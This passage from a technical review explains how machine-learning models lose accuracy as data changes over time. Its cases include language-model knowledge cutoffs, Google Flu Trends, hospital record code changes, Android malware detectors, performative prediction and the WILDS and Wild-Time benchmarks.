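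Seven years is not a general half-life for text. Reddit follows current events and gained users and topics throughout the period, and other sources may change more slowly. Valavi and colleagues also show, under simplifying assumptions, that larger collections lose a greater share of their value. The reason appears in the limit. A model trained on unlimited old text learns the old distribution P_old perfectly, and its average loss on current text is

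H(P_new) + KL(P_new ‖ P_old).

H is the unpredictability of the current text, which no model can avoid. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the extra loss from learning the wrong distribution. A model trained on a limited amount of current text also has extra loss, but this loss shrinks as the amount of text grows. Once it falls below the KL term, the model does better than one trained on any amount of old text, so even an infinite collection of old text is only as useful as a finite amount of current text.

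### Where current models' knowledge ends

Developers now release models within months of the end of their training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic later listed the same month for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026. These dates can overstate how current a model's knowledge is. In the model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind gives March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ends in July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, but the company calls the model's knowledge reliable only through February 2025.

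Researchers can check such dates by asking about events month by month. *LLMLagBench* (2025) does this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, looking for the points at which accuracy drops. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that first became public that month. The models answered without looking anything up. With four options, guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues fitted each model's monthly scores with a high level, a straight decline and a low level, and recorded the first month at the low level:

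| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | First month at low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The decline can be abrupt or slow. Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on facts from January 2025 and 27.2% on those from February, but the timing of the drop is uncertain, ranging from July 2024 to April 2025 across different samples of the questions. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall for facts from October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. This is probably because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so less had been written about the last months before the cutoff when the training data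 was collected. Harder questions probably do not explain the declines, since four older models scored close to 25% on the same questions and their scores fell less in the later months.

### Missing facts or weaker skill

A model can score lower on recent material because it lacks a fact or because it reasons less well about unfamiliar material. Li and colleagues tried to separate these two causes using company earnings. In one condition, a model had to recall a company's earnings per share for a past quarter, and an answer counted as right if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of the time for results published after its knowledge had fallen to the low level.

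In the other condition, the model got the company's four most recent sets of results and its official guidance, and had to forecast the same quarters. Sol's average error more than doubled between the earlier and later periods. But the error rose by about as much for Qwen2.5-72B, an older model that Li and colleagues included to check whether the later quarters were simply harder to forecast. They tested four newer models in this way, and none had a significantly larger increase in its main error measure than Qwen2.5-72B. Sol could no longer recall the results, but there was no clear sign that it had become worse at forecasting them.

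A test of investment judgment is harder to interpret. Models ranked 30 stocks and funds by expected return over the next month. On US assets, the correlation between the four newer models' rankings and the actual returns fell by an average of 0.33 after their knowledge cutoffs, measured relative to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. Some of their earlier success may have come from memorized price movements. Losing that advantage should have brought them down to the older model's level, but all four fell well below it. Chance may account for much of the difference, because three of the four had only three months of data after their cutoffs. On Chinese assets, there was no significant fall overall.

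Reasoning puzzles depend less on the news. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), six of nine models did better on puzzles posted between 2021 and April 2026 than on older ones. Some models scored lower on the newest puzzles, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The stated cutoffs of these three are later than those puzzles, so the cutoff can't explain their drop. The newest group had only 56 puzzles, too few to tell whether the other models scored lower because the puzzles were harder or because the puzzles were not in their training data.

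Knowledge and skill are not fully separable, because background facts help a model answer new questions. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports on six small open models that were trained further on newer text and then tested on questions about events after that text was written. Five of the six improved, and the average gain was 0.028 in F1, a score from 0 to 1. The newer text could not have contained the answers, but it could have mentioned developments already under way.

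A search can supply a fact missing from the training data if that fact is online. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered 88.1% of questions about emerging news correctly on average, and the top four exceeded 90%.

### Which year a model takes as the present

A model that lacks recent facts may also be wrong about today's date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used verb tense to measure which year a model treats as the present. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was" or "were". They tried successive years and took the first for which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than the past tense. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

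When a language model is asked directly what year it is, its answer can depend on its fine-tuning data. Two OLMo2 models, whose pretraining data ran to the end of 2023, gave answers averaging between 2011 and 2016 before any fine-tuning. After the first round of fine-tuning, both consistently answered 2023, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data.

Developers can state the date in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. When van Adrichem and colleagues did this for 351 different years, the models named the intended year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time. The models they tested were small by current standards. If larger ones behave the same way, a chatbot could give today's date correctly and still write about last month's election as if it had not happened yet.

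## When the same input comes to mean something else: hospital records, malware and search queries

Language models age mainly because new facts and words appear, but other models age because the process that produces their data changes. For example, a hospital may install new record software, or malware writers may learn what a detector looks for. The relationship the model learned between input and label can then stop holding, even if the inputs still look familiar.

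### Flu searches by people without flu

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's search queries. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google wanted an estimate for the current day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built the model. They checked how closely the frequency of each of 50 million common queries had followed the CDC's figures between 2003 and 2007, and kept the best 45. If Q is the share of all searches that use one of those 45 queries, and P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model is

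logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q) + ε,

where logit(P) is ln(P / (1 − P)), β₀ and β₁ are fitted numbers and ε is the error. On 42 later weeks that the team had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Every test week was newer than every training week, so the model had passed a fair test of whether it would last, at least for a year.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (2014), and Google rebuilt it that September. It had a larger failure in the winter of 2012–13. For the week of January 13, 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Its average error until that season had been 0.30 percentage points.

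Google's own account, *Google Disease Trends* by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, blames heavy media coverage of flu, which prompted worried but healthy people to search. The system filtered out sudden spikes in searches, but Google had designed the filter for news stories, whose effect usually fades within a week, and this surge lasted all season.

Media coverage that winter explains at most part of the error, because the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. Google had also changed its search engine, which by June 2011 was suggesting related searches and by February 2012 was returning possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could have led people without flu to search for flu terms. Outsiders could not test this directly because Google kept secret the queries it used for the estimates.

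Either way, this was concept shift: the same share of flu-related searches came to correspond to fewer doctor visits. There was some sign in the old data that the link was loose, since the 100 best-matching queries included some about high school basketball, which is popular in the US during flu season. None of those made the final 45. Ginsberg and colleagues also warned in 2009 that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates. Neither clue showed how large the error would be or when it would come. Newer data gave a better warning. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was 2.86% and the CDC's figure was 1.74%. The gap was only about one percentage point, but the estimate was already 64% too high.

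Retraining the same model on data up to 2012 would have lowered the January 2013 estimate to 8.21%, removing only about 40% of the error. Elastic net, a regression method that let Google weight each query separately, gave 5.82%, but Google tried it after the season's estimates had already proved wrong. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) found that the service's final version, from 2014, was not markedly better than earlier ones. Google closed the service in 2015.

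Kandula and Shaman got more from a simple correction that adjusted Google's estimate each week using the previous three weeks of estimates and CDC figures. It cut the mean squared error for 2012–13 by 80%. The method needs labels that arrive within weeks, whereas the bank in Hand's study had to wait two years for loan outcomes.

### A new code for the same heart rate

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced CareVue, the record system in its intensive-care units, with MetaVision. The code for heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045.

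Most researchers could not measure what this did to their models because their data lacked the true dates. They used MIMIC-III, a public dataset from these units in which each patient's dates were shifted by a random amount into the 22nd century to protect privacy. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the true years under a restricted agreement. Using 21,877 intensive-care stays, they trained models to predict whether a patient would die in the unit from the first 24 hours of 181 kinds of measurement. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained on all earlier years and tested on that year.

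They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows each model's average AUROC over the test years and its largest drop from the first test year to a later one. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks that process the measurements hour by hour.

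| Model | Average, raw codes | Average, grouped | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, the models' performance dropped sharply at the switch, and most did not recover quickly even though Nestor and colleagues retrained them every year. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new records. The others may have been slow to recover because most of their training data still used the old codes.

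For the grouped version, clinical experts sorted the 181 items into 68 categories, converted each category to common units and averaged the values. Items 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate", and three kinds of glucose test became one. Automatic substitutes worked less well. Grouping items by matching their text descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. The experts' grouping fits only this hospital's database, so another record system would need its own.

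The switch was partly covariate shift, because inputs appeared that were in no model's training data. It also changed what an empty field could mean. Before 2008, it could indicate that staff had not thought a test necessary; afterwards, it could mean that the result was stored under another number. No one could have predicted this from the old records alone, but someone who knew about the new software could have. The experts supplied the assumption the algorithms lacked, that a heart rate means the same thing whatever its code.

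Splitting the data at random largely hides the problem. When Nestor and colleagues mixed all the years together, the random forest scored 0.82 on raw codes, but it scored 0.76 when they tested it on later years. With grouped codes, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85. The Wild-Time benchmark includes tasks from MIMIC-IV, a later release of these records.

### Malware that its writers change to avoid detection

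Malware writers try to evade detectors. Many Android detectors judge an app by features such as the permissions it requests, which its manifest file lists. The makers of SoumniBot, a malicious Android program, obscure that file so that detectors cannot analyse it properly.

Published detectors nevertheless had F1 scores of up to 99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, retested two of them, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They chose the apps so that 10% were malware, close to most estimates of its share among Android apps. They first used the customary method, cross-validation, which shuffles the apps, divides them into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. DREBIN's F1 score for malware was 91 and MaMaDroid's was 83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years,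 the scores fell to 58 and 32.

Shuffling apps before splitting them into training and test sets makes a malware detector look more accurate than it would be in real use, because malware comes in families of closely related programs. After shuffling, nearly every family in the test set also has members in the training set, some of them newer than the apps being tested. In real use, new families keep appearing that the detector wasn't trained on.

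An unrealistic share of malware can hide the loss. With 90% malware in both training and test sets, MaMaDroid had an F1 score of 97 in the shuffled test and 96 in the dated one. A detector that called every app malicious would score about 95 on such data, because its precision would be 90% and its recall 100%.

The dated test also changed which detector looked best. A neural network using DREBIN's features did about as well as DREBIN on shuffled data. On the dated data, DREBIN was ahead for the first few months but averaged 58 over two years, against 64 for the network. Hand found the reverse with bank loans, where the more elaborate model lost its advantage first, so simplicity does not reliably predict which model will last.

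Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the test to just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained detectors on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for the in-distribution test. These are the results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
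| 2013–2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps changed less. They could also have stayed rare because the detector recognized fewer features over time and so flagged fewer apps of either kind. F1 fell unevenly, dropping sharply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, with better scores in between. The dataset has relatively little malware from 2017 and 2024, which by itself lowers F1, so the share of malware missed is the safer measure.

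Adding more kinds of features has not solved the problem. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) combined features from an app's files with records of what it did when run and a map of which functions call which. On the most distant test years, LightGBM's F1 was 47.9 with the best combination and 35.7 with file features alone. On nearer years, the combination gave no gain (39.7 against 40.3 for file features alone). The gain on distant years is uncertain, because scores varied widely from year to year and the table reports whichever combination did best.

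New malware families cause covariate shift because their features are unfamiliar. If malware writers imitate harmless apps, features that used to indicate safety now appear in malware, which is concept shift. Developers can't use old data to predict what the next family will look like, but if the data is dated, they can estimate how quickly a detector is likely to fail. For example, a developer in 2016 could have trained a detector on data from 2014 and tested it on data from 2015.

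### Predictions that change their own targets

A successful detector gives malware writers a reason to change their programs, so using the detector alters the data it will later receive. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects a default, and the higher rate makes the default more likely.

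To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 5% of a group of borrowers default at the ordinary rate, and that if the bank predicts a default rate q and charges accordingly, the actual rate becomes

R(q) = 0.05 + 0.5q.

The bank's old loans were all at the ordinary interest rate, so its first model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default. Once the bank acts on this prediction, 7.5% default. The retrained model predicts 7.5%, but 8.75% default. Repeated retraining brings the prediction towards 10%, where it matches the actual default rate, because 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Such a model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on data collected after its release would not change it.

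In general, the data distribution is a function D(θ) of the model's parameters θ. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows when repeated retraining converges. Let ε be the most the distribution can move per unit change in θ, γ a measure of how strongly the loss curves as θ changes, and β a measure of how much the loss's slope depends on the data. For suitably smooth losses, retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, this factor is 0.5 for the bank, which is why the gap to 10% halves each time.

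A stable model need not be the best one. When the bank predicts a 10% chance of default and 10% of borrowers default, its average squared error is 0.09, counting a default as 1 and a repaid loan as 0. If it predicted zero for everyone and charged the ordinary rate, 5% would default and the error would be 0.05. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, because it lowers the error by changing the outcomes instead of by learning about them.

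For the bank, this is concept shift if the interest rate is not among the model's inputs, because the same applicant is now more likely to default. Records of loans made at a single rate would not show the shift. Records of loans at varied rates might, if the bank had not already set those rates according to risk. Some performative effects instead make a prediction less accurate, as when a forecast of light traffic sends more drivers down a road. Google had a related problem on a small scale in 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the queries behind Flu Trends and searches for it rose at once.

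### The pandemic as a sudden break

Within weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed who came to hospital. Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tracked a model that predicted which patients in a UK emergency department would be admitted. Its weekly AUROC was stable until the pandemic and then fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Fewer people walked in, especially with wounds and similar injuries, so the patients who came were older on average and a larger share were admitted.

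The rise in admissions is label shift, and *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (2023) attributes the change in the model's scores to it. The area under the precision–recall curve went up, as it tends to when the outcome being predicted becomes more common. But label shift alone cannot explain the fall in AUROC, because AUROC compares admitted patients with those sent home and does not depend on how many there are of each. The missing walk-in patients are a likelier cause. Many of them were probably easy to recognize as not needing admission, and without them the remaining patients were harder to rank.

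The hospital could not have foreseen the problem from its 2019 records, and its monitoring was slow to show it. Duckworth and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in performance during the first few weeks, in March 2020. The 2023 paper, which studied deaths around surgery at another hospital, found that the mix of patients had almost returned to normal after the second wave, so data from before the pandemic became relevant again. But anaesthetists still recorded patients' physical condition more often than before.

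Some models showed no visible drop in performance during the first wave of COVID-19. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), a model's AUROC hardly changed, but a separate test that monitored the images and the model's outputs detected the pandemic's arrival after a delay.

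## How the loss over time is measured: WILDS, Wild-Time and dated test splits

Researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses over time by training it on older examples and testing it on newer ones. The measured loss depends on where they split the data, which later years they test on, and whether they account for newer examples being harder for any model. WILDS (2021) and Wild-Time (2022) are benchmarks for measuring such losses on data from real applications. Both include only datasets on which accuracy fell, so their averages can't be used to estimate the loss on a typical dataset.

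### Random splits and time splits

People usually make a test set by shuffling all the examples and holding some back. This hides ageing, as it did with the malware detectors, because the model learns from examples as recent as those in the test. In a time split, every training example is older than every test example.

Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on headlines from the news site HuffPost from 2012 to 2015, and it put 70.4% of those from 2016 to 2018 in the right category. When the training data came from all seven years, accuracy on the later headlines was 78.1%. A random split would have hidden this loss of almost eight points. The true loss may be somewhat smaller, because the paper does not say whether the researchers removed the added training headlines from the test set.

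A single time split measures one model at one date, so it cannot show whether a model trained two years earlier would have lasted as well, or whether the later examples were harder. Answering those questions requires several models and several test periods.

### The drift matrix

A drift matrix is a table of scores with one row per training period and one column per test period. A(t, τ) is the accuracy of a model trained on data from period t and tested on data from period τ. Here is a small one with invented percentages, in which each model learned from a single year's data:

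| Training year | Tested on 2012 | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 82 | 77 | 66 |
| 2015 | 79 | 80 | 70 |
| 2018 | 74 | 76 | 72 |

The top row shows that the 2012 model gets 82% of examples right in its own year, 77% three years later and 66% after six years, a fall of 16 points.

The last column tests all three models on 2018 examples. The 2012 model scores 66%, down from 82% on examples from its own year. The 2018 model scores 72%, so old training data accounts for only six points of that 16-point fall. The other ten points arise because the 2018 examples are harder, even for a model trained on data from that year.

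The cells below the diagonal show models tested on data older than their training data. The 2018 model scores 74% on 2012 examples, eight points below the 2012 model. Newer training data therefore hurts performance on an older test, as it did for the language models tested on news from 2011.

### WILDS and the satellite images

Koh and colleagues divided each of the ten WILDS datasets into labelled domains, such as the data from one hospital, region or span of years. The training and test sets are weighted mixtures of these domains, just as a dated dataset is a mixture of periods. In some tasks the test domains are absent from training. For example, a model must find tumours in tissue from a hospital that contributed no training data. In other tasks, every test domain appears in training but in a different proportion, and the usual score is the accuracy on the model's worst domain.

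A dataset had to meet three criteria to be included in WILDS. The shift had to cause a large drop in performance under standard training. The split and the score had to reflect a real application, which the team checked with experts in the field. The training data had to come from several domains and be labeled by domain, so that an algorithm had some chance of learning what changes between them and what doesn't.

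Only one of the ten tasks, FMoW-WILDS, tests models on later years than they were trained on. FMoW stands for Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images from over 200 countries. The model classifies each image as one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. It trains on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2012. The later test set has 22,108 images from 2016 and 2017. A separate test set of 11,327 images from the training years gives the in-distribution score. The training locations do not appear in either test set.

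Each image also belongs to one of five regions. These are the accuracies of standard training on the two test sets:

| Region | 2002–2012 | 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Accuracy falls by 6.7 points overall but by almost 37 points in Africa, which supplies few of the images and so has little effect on the overall figure. On images from the training years, Africa was one of the two easiest regions. A developer who checked each region with a random split would have missed the problem, because it appears only when the model is tested on images from later years.

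Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions over the period. A shortage of training images can't be the only cause, since Oceania also has few and accuracy there fell much less. The drop also doesn't seem to come from one new camera. The WorldView-3 satellite began supplying images in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually.

To find out how much of the loss came from harder images, the team trained a second model on the same number of images, half from the early years and half from 2013 onwards. They tested it on the same later images as the first model:

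| Score on later images | Early images only | Early and later images |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| Images from 2017 | 48.1% | 54.3% |
| Worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% |

Training on some later images recovered 4.4 of the 6.7 points lost overall. The first model's worst-region accuracy had fallen 26.0 points from 58.3% on early images, and training on some later images recovered 16.3 of those points. Most of the loss therefore came from the shift. The control probably underestimates the shift's share, because the second model had to fit both periods. A model trained only on later images would make a cleaner comparison, but there were too few later images to match the original training set in size.

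The test was also slightly easier than real use. Koh and colleagues decided when to stop training, and chose other settings, by checking scores on images from 2013 to 2015, which a developer in 2012 would not have had.

### Shifts that cost little

The WILDS appendix describes several distribution shifts that the benchmark leaves out because they caused little or no drop in performance when tested. Two of them were shifts over time.

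Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict the rating of an Amazon product review, from one to five stars, from its text. They trained it on a million reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018, where its accuracy averaged 76.0%. A model trained on reviews from the test years was more accurate in every year, but by no more than 1.1 percentage points.

They did the same with reviews from Yelp, training on a million from 2006 to 2013 and testing on 2014 to 2019. Here a model trained on the later years had an advantage of about three points at most, in 2018. This agrees with the earlier finding that Yelp ratings were the slowest to age of the tasks in *Time Waits for No One!*

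The Yelp result also shows how a change in difficulty can hide ageing. The later reviews were easier, so the older model averaged 76.0% on them, compared with 71.4% on the reviews it had trained on. Only the comparison with a newer model showed that the older one had fallen behind.

Another excluded test looked at a shift in time of day, which is not ageing. A model had to tell which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, appeared in photographs taken from cars. It trained on a roughly even mix of daytime and other images, and scored 87.1% on that mix and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. Earlier studies had found that models did worse at night when they had to draw a box around each object. Tail lights may be enough to show that a car is present, but not where its edges are. Whether a shift lowers accuracy depends on the task as well as on how much the images change.

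### Wild-Time

Wild-Time has five dated datasets, one of which supplies two tasks:

- Yearbook has 37,189 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, which a model must sort by gender.
- FMoW-Time reuses the satellite images from WILDS.
- MIMIC-IV has hospital records. From the codes for a patient's diagnoses and treatments, a model predicts whether the patient will die in hospital or, in the other task, return within 15 days.
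- HuffPost has 63,907 headlines in 11 categories.
- The arXiv dataset has about two million titles of research papers, which a model must sort into 172 subject categories.

Some of the dates are only approximate. To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year range for each hospital admission. The arXiv dataset uses the date of a paper's latest update, so some titles are older than their recorded dates.

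The main test, called Eval-Fix, uses one time split. If R_t is the model's score on test year t, and there are m test years, the two summary scores are

Avg = (1/m) Σ R_t and Worst = min R_t.

The average gives every test year equal weight, however many examples it has. For the 2012 model in the invented matrix, tested on 2015 and 2018, the average is (77 + 66)/2 = 71.5 and the worst score is 66.

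The other test, Eval-Stream, imitates a developer who updates a model regularly. It scores the model after each of T training periods on the next K periods:

Avg_stream = (1/(TK)) Σ_t Σ_j A(t, t + j)

Worst_stream = (1/T) Σ_t min_j A(t, t + j)

In both formulas j runs from 1 to K, so the scores use the cells just to the right of the diagonal in the drift matrix. With K = 1, the average for the invented matrix is (77 + 70)/2 = 73.5. Yao and colleagues set K to ten years for Yearbook, six for satellite images and paper titles, and three for headlines. For the hospital tasks they used the next three-year block.

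The table shows the Eval-Fix results for standard training. All scores are percentages correct except those for mortality, which are AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training years | Test years | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| FMoW-Time | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
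| Mortality | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| HuffPost | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| arXiv | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The paper gives conflicting training years for FMoW-Time, and those in the table are the ones that match its image counts.

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, which does not match these results. The six drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-distribution score. Using each task's worst test year raises the average to 17.7 points, or 22%, so the abstract's figure is closer to a worst-year loss than to an average one.

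No single average describes the six tasks well, because random guessing would score differently on them. It would give an AUROC of 50 on the mortality task but under 1% accuracy on the 172 subject categories, if the guesses were spread evenly. The mortality model's score fell by 20%, but the 18.0 points it lost were 44% of the 40.9 points by which it had beaten chance. That result is also uncertain, because scores on the later years had a standard deviation of 9.0 points across three training runs, compared with 0.3 for the satellite images.

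The measured drop also depends on the test years. Wild-Time and WILDS train on the same 76,863 satellite images. Wild-Time's test begins in 2013, right after the training data ends, and it reports a drop of 4.0 points. WILDS's test begins in 2016, and it reports a drop of 6.7 points. On images from 2017 alone, the drop in WILDS was 11.6 points.

Losses do not always grow with time. On Yearbook, models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, although the later portraits were further in time from the training data. A test that stopped in 1986 would have suggested a steady decline.

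Yao and colleagues also compared thirteen training methods on these tasks, none of which consistently beat standard training.

### Datasets chosen because accuracy fell

WILDS and Wild-Time include only datasets on which models showed a substantial drop in performance. This makes sense for comparing training methods, since a method can't be shown to close a gap that doesn't exist. But it means neither benchmark can be used to estimate how often models lose accuracy over time, or how much they usually lose.

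Yao and colleagues also selected the split date for each Wild-Time dataset. They considered dates that left between 40% and 80% of the data for training, ran standard training at each one, and kept the date with the largest drop in performance. The table therefore shows the largest drop among the dates tried for each task, and a developer who picked a date for some other reason should expect a smaller drop.

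They also left out two time-stamped datasets. One contained a year of weather measurements, from which a model had to predict the level of precipitation. Accuracy on the later months was 46.1% with earlier training data and 47.6% with data from all months, too small a difference to qualify. In the other, a model had to predict how strongly candidate drugs bind to proteins. The correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.36 with older training data and 0.72 with data from all years. That loss was large enough, but it came suddenly in 2017, and the benchmark accepts only gradual shifts.

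WILDS and Wild-Time together describe nine dated datasets, including the rejected ones. Losses were small on three of them, the Amazon reviews, the Yelp reviews and the weather data. So even when a dataset spans years, a model trained on its older part does not always do much worse on its newer part. These nine datasets can't reliably show how common such cases are, because researchers look for temporal shift where they expect to find it.

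### Older models or harder data

To check whether the later examples were harder, Yao and colleagues added later data to the training set, as they had with the headlines. Accuracy on later examples rose from 45.9% to 52.1% for paper titles and from 54.1% to 57.8% for satellite images. For mortality, AUROC rose from 72.9 to 91.0. This removed most or all of the drop in these three tasks, so harder data explains little of it.

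The paper says the control rules out difficulty on every task, without acknowledging that readmission is an exception. Accuracy on the later years fell from 61.3% to 57.2% when later records were added to the training data, so for this task the control gives no evidence that old training data was the problem. The later patients may have been harder to predict, or training on the mixed records may have gone badly.

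Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, proposed measures that correct for difficulty using the drift matrix. The temporal transfer ratio divides an older model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the test period itself:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

In the invented matrix, the 2015 model scores 80% on 2015 data and 70% on 2018 data, while the 2018 model scores 72% on 2018 data. The ratio is 70/72 = 0.97, so the older model keeps 97% of the accuracy that fresh training data would give. Of the ten points the 2015 model loses, eight come from harder data and two from its age. If an older model beats the newer one, Iovine and colleagues set the ratio to 1.

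The stability horizon is the longest gap at which the ratio still reaches a chosen level δ:

SH_δ(t) = max{h ≥ 0 : g(t, t + h) ≥ δ}

For the invented 2012 model, the ratio is 77/80 = 0.96 after three years and 66/72 = 0.92 after six. Its horizon is six years if δ is 0.90 and three years if δ is 0.95. If a model's ratio falls below δ and later recovers, the formula still counts the years below δ as part of the horizon.

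The temporal adaptation score divides the older model's average accuracy over the next n periods by the average accuracy of models trained on each of those periods. For the 2012 model, this is 71.5/76 = 0.94.

A fourth measure, the drift horizon, adds up how far a model's accuracy has moved from its starting level and records when the total passes a limit. It compares the model with its own earlier score, so unlike the other measures, it does not correct for difficulty. It also counts an improvement as drift.

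Iovine and colleagues applied the adaptation score to Yearbook, training a standard model on each year's portraits separately. Accuracy averaged 94.7% in the training year and 91.8% in later years, and the average adaptation score was 96.8%. The loss is much smaller than in Wild-Time's main test, where a single model was tested up to 43 years after its training period. But the lowest adaptation score was 73.1%, so some models lost a lot of accuracy over time.

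Their main example comes from another method, which combines pretraining on unlabelled images with a classifier that learns from a stream of data. Around 1970 it scored 99% on the current year and 77% on later years, but its adaptation score was about 90%, so models trained on the later years would have averaged about 77/0.9 = 86%. Of the 22 points lost, about 13 were lost because the later portraits were harder and 9 because the model was out of date.

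How hard the portraits seem depends on the model used for comparison. Yao and colleagues' control model, trained on portraits from all years, was only slightly less accurate on those from after 1970 (94.6%) than on earlier ones (98.0%). Iovine and colleagues compared each model with one trained on a single year, and Wild-Time has only about 500 training portraits a year for the early 1970s. Some of the difficulty they measured may therefore come from small training sets.

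On the satellite images, correcting for difficulty made the loss look larger. Standard training scored 31.9% in the training year and 25.7% in later years, so it kept 81% of its starting accuracy. Its adaptation score was 74.6%, because models trained on the later years did better than those trained on the earlier ones. Much of that advantage probably comes from the number of images, since Wild-Time has 1,338 training images from 2007 and 21,404 from 2012. Comparing a 2007 model with a 2012 model on 2012 images therefore measures the benefit of sixteen times as many examples as well as newer ones. A fair test of age would use equal numbers from each year, as Luu and colleagues tried to do with text.

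The same study gives an average stability horizon of 4.5 years for standard training on these images. It set δ at 0.6, so a model counted as stable as long as it kept at least 60% of the accuracy of a newly trained one. Few developers would accept a loss that large, and a stricter threshold could only shorten the horizon. The test also covered no more than six years. For the one method with year-by-year results in the paper, four of the ten models were still above the threshold when the test ended.

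This limit undermines the paper's more general suggestion that adaptation stops working after about six years. The average drift horizon was between 6.0 and 6.7 years for every method, but the averages cluster near six because that is where the test ends. A model that never passed the limit was recorded as lasting seven years, which happened in eight out of ten cases for the method with yearly results.

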